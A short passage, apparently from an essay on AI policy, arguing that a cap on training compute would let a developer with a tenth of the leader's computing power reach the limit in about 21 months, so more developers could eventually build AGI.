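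Such a limit would also help followers catch up. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could keep enlarging its training runs while the leader's stayed the same size. If its spending grew 2.5-fold a year and chips improved 1.5-fold a year, it would reach the limit in about 21 months. AGI would probably come later, but more developers would be able to build it.
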